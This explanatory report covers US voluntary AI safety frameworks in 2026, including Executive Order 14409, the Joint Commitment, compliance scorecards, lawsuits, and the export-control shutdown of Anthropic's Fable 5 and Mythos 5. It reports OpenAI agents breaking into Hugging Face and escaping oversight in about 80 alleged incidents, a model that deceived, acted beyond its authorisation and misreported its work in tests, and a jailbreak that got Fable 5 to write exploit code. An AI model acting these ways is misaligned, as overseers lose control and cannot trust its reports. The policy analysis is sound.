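# Voluntary AI safety frameworks and government leverage: is participation voluntary when the state can withdraw a product?

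## What do voluntary AI safety frameworks ask of companies?

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of safety practices that an AI developer may adopt or decline without breaking any law. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have joined several, most at the US government's invitation. Although no US federal statute requires them to, they have promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, let government scientists examine new models before release, and hire outside auditors.

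On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the government used export control law to force offline two models already released by Anthropic, a leading developer. The voluntary review did not yet exist, and officials had until August to design it. Any company now considering joining such a framework knows that the same government can take its product off the market. Whether it chooses freely depends partly on what it would be agreeing to. The documents described as voluntary differ from one another and are unclear in places.

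### Frontier models and the case for early access

The frameworks concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most advanced models in use. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so its developer cannot list in advance everything a user might do with it. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few companies try. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release models that come close to the American frontier, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

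Developers release models in two ways, and the difference affects what a government can do. Most of the leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, which they can switch off. Other developers, including many Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall their copies.

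Officials want to see new models early largely because the models can find flaws in software. This ability helps both engineers who want to repair the flaws and criminals who want to exploit them, and whoever gets a model first has the advantage. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the June order was partly a response to a crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model, when AI found flaws faster than people could disclose and patch them. It says the technology can find 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities a month, meaning flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Early access lets agencies measure how well a model can attack software, and lets the operators of banks, hospitals and power grids test their own systems with it before attackers can use it against them.

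The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, likens this approach to the treatment of dual-use goods. These goods, such as sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, have both civilian and military uses and fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The comparison is apt, but companies may not welcome it, because governments require licences for dual-use goods rather than relying on voluntary review.

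### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Companies began making these promises on 21 July 2023, when Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection came to President Joe Biden's White House. The reporters O'Brien and Miller wrote that the seven agreed to test the security of their systems, partly through independent experts, including for biological and cyber dangers. The companies also agreed to set up ways to report vulnerabilities, use digital watermarks to help people tell AI-generated images from real ones, and make public the flaws and risks of their technology, including its effects on fairness and bias.

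Michigan Public (2023) noted that the White House had no exact plan for dealing with a company that fell short. The president's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, still promised to use "every lever that we have", though he did not name the levers. His remark is an early example of a background threat, the stated or implied prospect that a government will use its powers if voluntary action falls short.

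Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said that the administration was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation. The signatories therefore had reason to expect that voluntary promises would not be the final arrangement. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the following month. Apple became the sixteenth signatory to the commitments in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). Congress passed no general law on frontier models, and Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

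In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the 2023 commitments in Washington: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The second promise went further than anything in the 2023 commitments, since keeping it might mean giving up a product. But each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed it.

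In a third kind of arrangement, companies gave the government their models to test. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which NIST would receive their major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. By June 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI were also testing models with CAISI before release, The Next Web reported.

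The Department of Commerce includes both NIST, which houses CAISI, and the bureau that issues export licences. A developer that voluntarily gives CAISI a model to test is therefore dealing with the same department that can restrict the model's sale. This overlap predates the 2024 agreements, and nothing suggests that either side gave it much thought when they signed.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

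According to The Next Web, a stricter draft from May 2026 required a 90-day review before release and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. AI companies objected that mandatory testing would slow them down while Chinese rivals faced nothing similar. On 21 May Trump rejected the draft and cancelled the signing event because he worried it would weaken the American lead in AI. The version he signed in private on 2 June had a 30-day window and let companies decline to take part.

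Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) describes the review. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up, in consultation with NIST and several White House offices.

Officials must first develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's advanced cyber abilities, and choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The threshold is based only on cyber ability, so it excludes biological and chemical dangers, which the companies had promised to look for in earlier years, and the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions.

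Because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot tell on its own whether its model exceeds it. The framework therefore first offers developers a discussion with the government, while the model is still in development, to establish whether the model is covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the government controls how much a company learns about the test.

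If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that the developer and the government choose together to use the model before its general release. The order does not specify how much time passes between the release to partners and general release. Press accounts that describe a 30-day preview before public release may therefore understate the delay that a participating company faces.

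The last step is choosing trusted partners. Its stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might qualify, since an earlier section directs officials to help them obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These partners are also the developer's customers, so a company that joins the framework gives the government a say in who gets its best product first.

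Section 3 of the order assigns every task to officials. Developers are mentioned only as parties who "would be able to" take part, under conditions that protect their confidential information and intellectual property and limit how the government may use the model. The order has no provision for what happens if testers find something alarming. The review involves no approval, so testers cannot refuse approval, and a company that completes the review gains no safe harbour, meaning protection from later action for having followed a set procedure.

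Section 3(c) gives companies limited protection against mandatory licensing. It bars anyone from reading "this section" as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute new AI models. The clause covers only section 3, so an official could still impose such a requirement if a statute authorised it. Under section 5, nothing in the order is to "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law already grants to a department or agency. Section 5 also denies that the order creates any right that a party could enforce against the United States in court, so a company facing a licensing demand could not rely on section 3(c) to sue.

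Presidents put clauses like those of section 5 at the end of most executive orders, so there is no need to suppose that the drafters had Anthropic in mind. The effect was specific all the same. The Commerce Department's export powers stood exactly where they had stood before, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models ten days later contradicted no clause of the order. (Withdrawal here means taking a released model out of use, whether by direct order or because an order leaves no other way to comply.)

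The White House's fact sheet from the day of the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, omits the words "in this section" from the order's statement that "nothing shall be construed" to authorise a mandatory licensing requirement for AI models. The order supports only the conclusion that this particular review would not become a licence by its own force. An executive who read the fact sheet alone could reasonably have concluded that the administration had given up licensing altogether.

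The voluntary framework might still become a licensing system by habit. Under de facto licensing, companies wait for government approval before release even though no law requires it, and section 3(c) does not prevent this because it concerns only mandatory requirements. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider the suspension of Anthropic's model alongside the order, including the effect on whether companies comply. It also identified the opposite risk, that the government will miss the models it most needs to see if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

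### The framework that nobody published

Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework document is not. An official told Axios that the document being unclassified did not mean the government would publish it, according to tportal's Croatian-language report *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*.

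Even the companies did not all know the terms equally well. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said on 4 August, hours before a White House briefing, that those three companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details. Both reports can be true if the final text went beyond the draft. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it did, little would change for a company that already worked with CAISI. A developer without an invitation was in a worse position because it had to decide whether to accept terms it could not read.

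Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed sources. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three people who said that the review would not apply to open-weight models. The reporters added that such models were not yet as capable as the best American products, which may explain the exemption. The exemption is still odd, because no government can withdraw an open-weight model after release, which makes checking it beforehand especially important.

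Fortune reported that some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review, and that some argued customers might drift towards closed models that looked "government-approved". If customers do come to treat the review as a seal of quality, companies will have a commercial reason to join, apart from any legal or security reason.

Fortune also reported that during the 30-day window, submitted models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". The phrase may refer to the developer's own staff. If it does, joining would hold up work on the model as well as imposing a month's wait, because engineers who cannot freely use a model cannot keep improving it or preparing it for customers.

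As of 10 September, the White House had not released the framework or indicated when it might, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review or even say whether the company took part, so the public learns of participation only when someone chooses to disclose it. In early September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Critics, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, have asked for the framework's text. Until it is public, outsiders can't tell what a company accepts by joining, although they know what Trump told officials to build.

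### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The next voluntary document was public from the start. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (That day, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

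The June order offers the government a look at a model in the weeks before its release. The Joint Commitment covers how a company supervises itself, during training as well as after release, and gives the government no access. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of its core, which is four layers of control. First, the company uses "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developer intends. These controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth,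 an independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The arrangement resembles how listed companies handle their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and an audit committee of the board. In accounting, the auditor applies standards that the company did not write, and in the United States a public body inspects the auditors of listed companies. The Joint Commitment has no equivalent yet. The signatories agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices", so the standards will come from the companies under audit. They may also choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the document names no penalty for a company that does not comply, as Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* observed.

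It is unclear how much the government pressed the companies to sign. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, relayed reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it himself. If that is right, a signatory wrote the terms and the state adopted them. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, attended the White House meeting but did not sign this time, so a large company could evidently decline in front of the president. However, Anthropic did sign, and two of its products had been forced offline three months earlier. The accord's text suggests that the companies were not compelled. They committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required" and allowed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

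A voluntary commitment can have legal consequences even without a penalty clause. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, welcomed the accord partly because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company for breaking a public commitment. But Cato's analysis also lists what the accord leaves open. No agency is responsible for deciding whether a company's controls are "robust", and a company does not know whether a clean audit protects it from legal action. Nothing rules out a response far heavier than a fine, such as a market ban through export controls, of the kind Anthropic had already faced. Cato complains that the signatories spelled out industry's duties but not the government's.

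The September text set no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December 2026. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board is weaker. In the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

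These are the first deadlines that anyone outside the companies can check, and most of them will be easy to meet. Hiring an auditor, for example, only requires signing a contract. Each company will write its own minimum standards for the controls being audited, and the deadline for those standards falls a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. The pledges remain voluntary, and, as Stan noted, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

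## Have AI companies kept promises that no one could enforce?

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment face no stated penalty if they miss its deadlines, so the best guide to what they will do is how companies treated their earlier promises. Critics often call such promises empty, which may mean that companies break them or that companies do only what they would have done anyway. Researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence about whether companies kept their promises, but very little about whether the promises changed what they did.

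### Scores on the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

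The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
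| Information sharing | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities and flaws | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Both figures for the security of model weights come from Wang and colleagues, who give Palantir no points in one count and full marks in the other. Weight security scores lowest in both counts, which is troubling because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's controls. The 92% for watermarking overstates the companies' performance, because half the signatories made no audio or image models and had nothing to watermark. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

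These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish any. A company with excellent security might have good reason not to describe it. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point by working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

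Compliance with the Seoul commitments of 2024 is easier to check. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, so an unpublished one would not count. By November 2025, eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### Promises that change after publication

The twelve companies that did publish frameworks could largely decide what to put in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger promises were clearly possible.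 The grades measure how demanding the promises are, not whether companies keep them, but a less demanding promise is easier to keep. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, so a company could decide against such a step without breaking its promise.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest recent scorecard. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top scores as 2.66 (a C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek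 and Mistral failed. The grades cover safety practice in general, so a poor grade does not imply a broken promise.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% of which weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Where companies had published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not specifically identify 64% of the material changes, and for 30% they did not mention even the general type of change. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The percentages are approximate, because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. Even so, a company could comply fully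 with its current framework and still do less than it had promised two years earlier.

### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's Astra

Anthropic made the best-known retreat. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had an exception. From the policy's second version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

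On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. It also turned its plan for security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It promised to report regularly on the overall risk from its models and to publish a list of non-binding safety goals.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for revising its policy: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could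 trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They came to support the revision because they preferred openness to a promise that the company would not keep. But they worried that Anthropic would still be judging its own progress, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic changed the rule before having to apply it, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. The change is good evidence that a company can escape an inconvenient promise by rewriting it, though it does little to show that Anthropic broke one. While the policy lasted, it seems to have affected what Anthropic did. The company says the policy helped lead it to develop filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

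OpenAI is the main example of restraint. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had already interrupted some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. It did not restart a large training run until 28 August.

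A month later OpenAI shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did more than it was authorised to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

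OpenAI set that bar itself, and neither Rai nor Mint mentions a published commitment that required the company to hold the model back. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers have little use for a model that acts without permission and misreports its work. A leading developer evidently will give up a planned release when no law requires it, but a promise may have had nothing to do with the decision. The August pause is better evidence that promises matter, because OpenAI linked it to its past statements, telling Axios that it had "always said we would take action" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

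### Vague wording, competition or no outside check?

Vague wording makes it hard to hold a company to a promise, because the company can settle what the promise means after releasing the product. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against rogue behaviour that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

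Vague wording does not explain the pattern in the 2023 scores. Wang and colleagues' clearest example of vague wording was the commitment on societal risks, with its pledges to protect children and advance privacy. Companies averaged 55% on that commitment but only 34% on rewarding people who report flaws, which is much easier to define and check. Vague wording apparently made points easier to earn, so it probably hides weak compliance more than it causes it.

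The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten signatories. These six companies are in the closest race, so they should have done worst if competition were the main cause. This doesn't rule competition out, because the leaders are also richer and attract more scrutiny, and many of the 2023 promises demanded little of them.

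Competition should matter more for an expensive promise, such as a pledge to pause, but the evidence for this consists mostly of companies' own explanations. A company that wants to drop a promise for other reasons can always blame its rivals. OpenAI's August pause does not fit the competition theory well, because it came days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down and while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

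The absence of an outside check is the hardest explanation to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardised external audits exist, so there is no group of audited companies to compare with the rest. Companies scored above average on public reporting, which outsiders can easily verify. But that may also be because companies like to advertise their models, and all sixteen reported what their models could do.

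The data therefore give some reason to doubt that vague wording is the main cause, but they do not show how much is due to competition and how much to the lack of a check, since the companies faced both at once. The auditors promised under the Joint Commitment could help a good deal if companies fall short because nobody is looking. But if the cause is fear of losing ground to rivals, an auditor will mostly document the problem, and only something that binds those rivals too, such as a law or a credible threat, is likely to change what companies do.

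### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

The Cato Institute thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company for breaking the Joint Commitment. The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them, but breaking a promise is not in itself an offence. A company that says it tests every model when it does not risks FTC action, while one that says it "aims to" test them runs much less risk. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, is no longer making the statement, but it may still be liable for what it said earlier. The FTC does not appear to have used this power against a frontier developer over a safety commitment.

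California can enforce safety frameworks more directly. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though they still choose most of its content. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Zhu. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

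The law may encourage companies to promise less, or to put their more ambitious promises in a separate document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). Its older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond those duties. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. It is uncertain how far SB 53 applies to promises that a company makes only outside its compliance document.

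The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could have become the first test of SB 53. According to Nolan, OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action under the law appears to have followed.

Contracts are a third possibility. A government agency or a business customer can write a safety promise into a purchase agreement and sue or cancel if the developer breaks it, although members of the public usually cannot enforce a contract they are not party to. Wang and colleagues describe the 2024 testing agreements with NIST as memoranda of understanding, which often create no enforceable duties. No agency or customer appears to have sued a developer for breach of contract over a promise in a safety framework.

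State attorneys general have instead turned to older, more general laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its deceptive and unfair trade practices law, with other claims including negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of concealing ChatGPT's dangers from the public (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users more than promises about frontier testing.

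On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, a condition that endangers the community at large. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state counts at least 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer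 has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

That account does not mention a claim under SB 53, nor do the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) or the Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, although the complaint may contain one. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so if the state wins on that ground alone, other developers might learn to say less about their safety practices. The nuisance claim could be brought even against a developer that had made no promises.

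## What happened when the US government took a released model off the market?

Lawsuits like Florida's and California's can take years to reach a judgment, but export controls work much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm the company had taken its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for all users. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

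Anthropic had worked with government testers on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, much as the voluntary frameworks ask companies to do. The case is therefore a guide to how much protection a company gets by cooperating.

### One model, two products

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. It offered Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets chosen organisations use Mythos models to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. Fable 5 was the version for the general public.

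Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as one of the main safeguards. These smaller AI systems check requests and answers and block the ones that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to allow only requests that looked clearly safe, which meant they also blocked many harmless ones.

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of answer, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. Anthropic warned at launch that probably no model could resist every jailbreak. It aimed to keep any successful ones narrow or very hard to produce.

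Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company had told Reuters the government had approved the release. If so, the approval had no legal weight, because Executive Order 14409, signed a week before the launch, created neither an approval nor a safe harbour.

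### Why officials already distrusted Anthropic

The administration and Anthropic had been in conflict for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

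A second dispute concerned who could use Mythos. *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, bases its account on two White House officials. They said the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut that company off. By then, officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to use export controls, while others in the administration thought that was too drastic.

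So some officials were thinking about export controls several weeks before anyone reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic said nobody threatened the company with them until 12 June.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon reported the findings to Anthropic.

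On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House, and officials there encouraged him to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said the subject came up by chance, on a call arranged for something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

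Senior officials, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, met on Friday morning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others. They urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei replied that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a general one. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026).

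The letter followed that afternoon. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to require an export licence from a single company without public rulemaking. Anthropic also faced a 90-minute deadline, but accounts differ on when it began. Herrera and Nolan place the deadline before the letter, whereas *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, treats it as the time allowed for obeying the letter.

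Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the problem. Both accounts can be accurate, because Lutnick could name a general danger without identifying the flaw that created it.

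### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

The letter did not require Anthropic to stop serving US citizens, but they lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Anthropic would therefore have had to identify every foreign national using the models within the United States, as well as block users in other countries.

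Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but the letter took effect at once, and the company said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Shutting down both models for everyone was the only safe way to comply, given the threat of prosecution. Michael Semick, a Seattle entrepreneur who was using Fable 5 to build software for a new company, was among those who lost access. He told the Washington Post that the loss would slow him down but not stop him.

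The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

It isn't known whether officials chose this wording because they expected a total shutdown, but they got the result they had requested by phone a few hours earlier. The Commerce Department's authority to issue such an order is contested, partly because customers use the models remotely and never receive a copy.

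### Two accounts of 12 June

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, venture capitalist and former White House AI and crypto czar, publicly gave the administration's version the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". Other officials spoke anonymously. Anthropic's version comes from its own statements and from people close to the company.

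| Point in dispute | Sacks and administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the flaw | The jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable | It revealed minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find |
| Response to the request | Anthropic put keeping its product on sale ahead of safety | The order was a misunderstanding, and a narrow flaw did not justify a recall |
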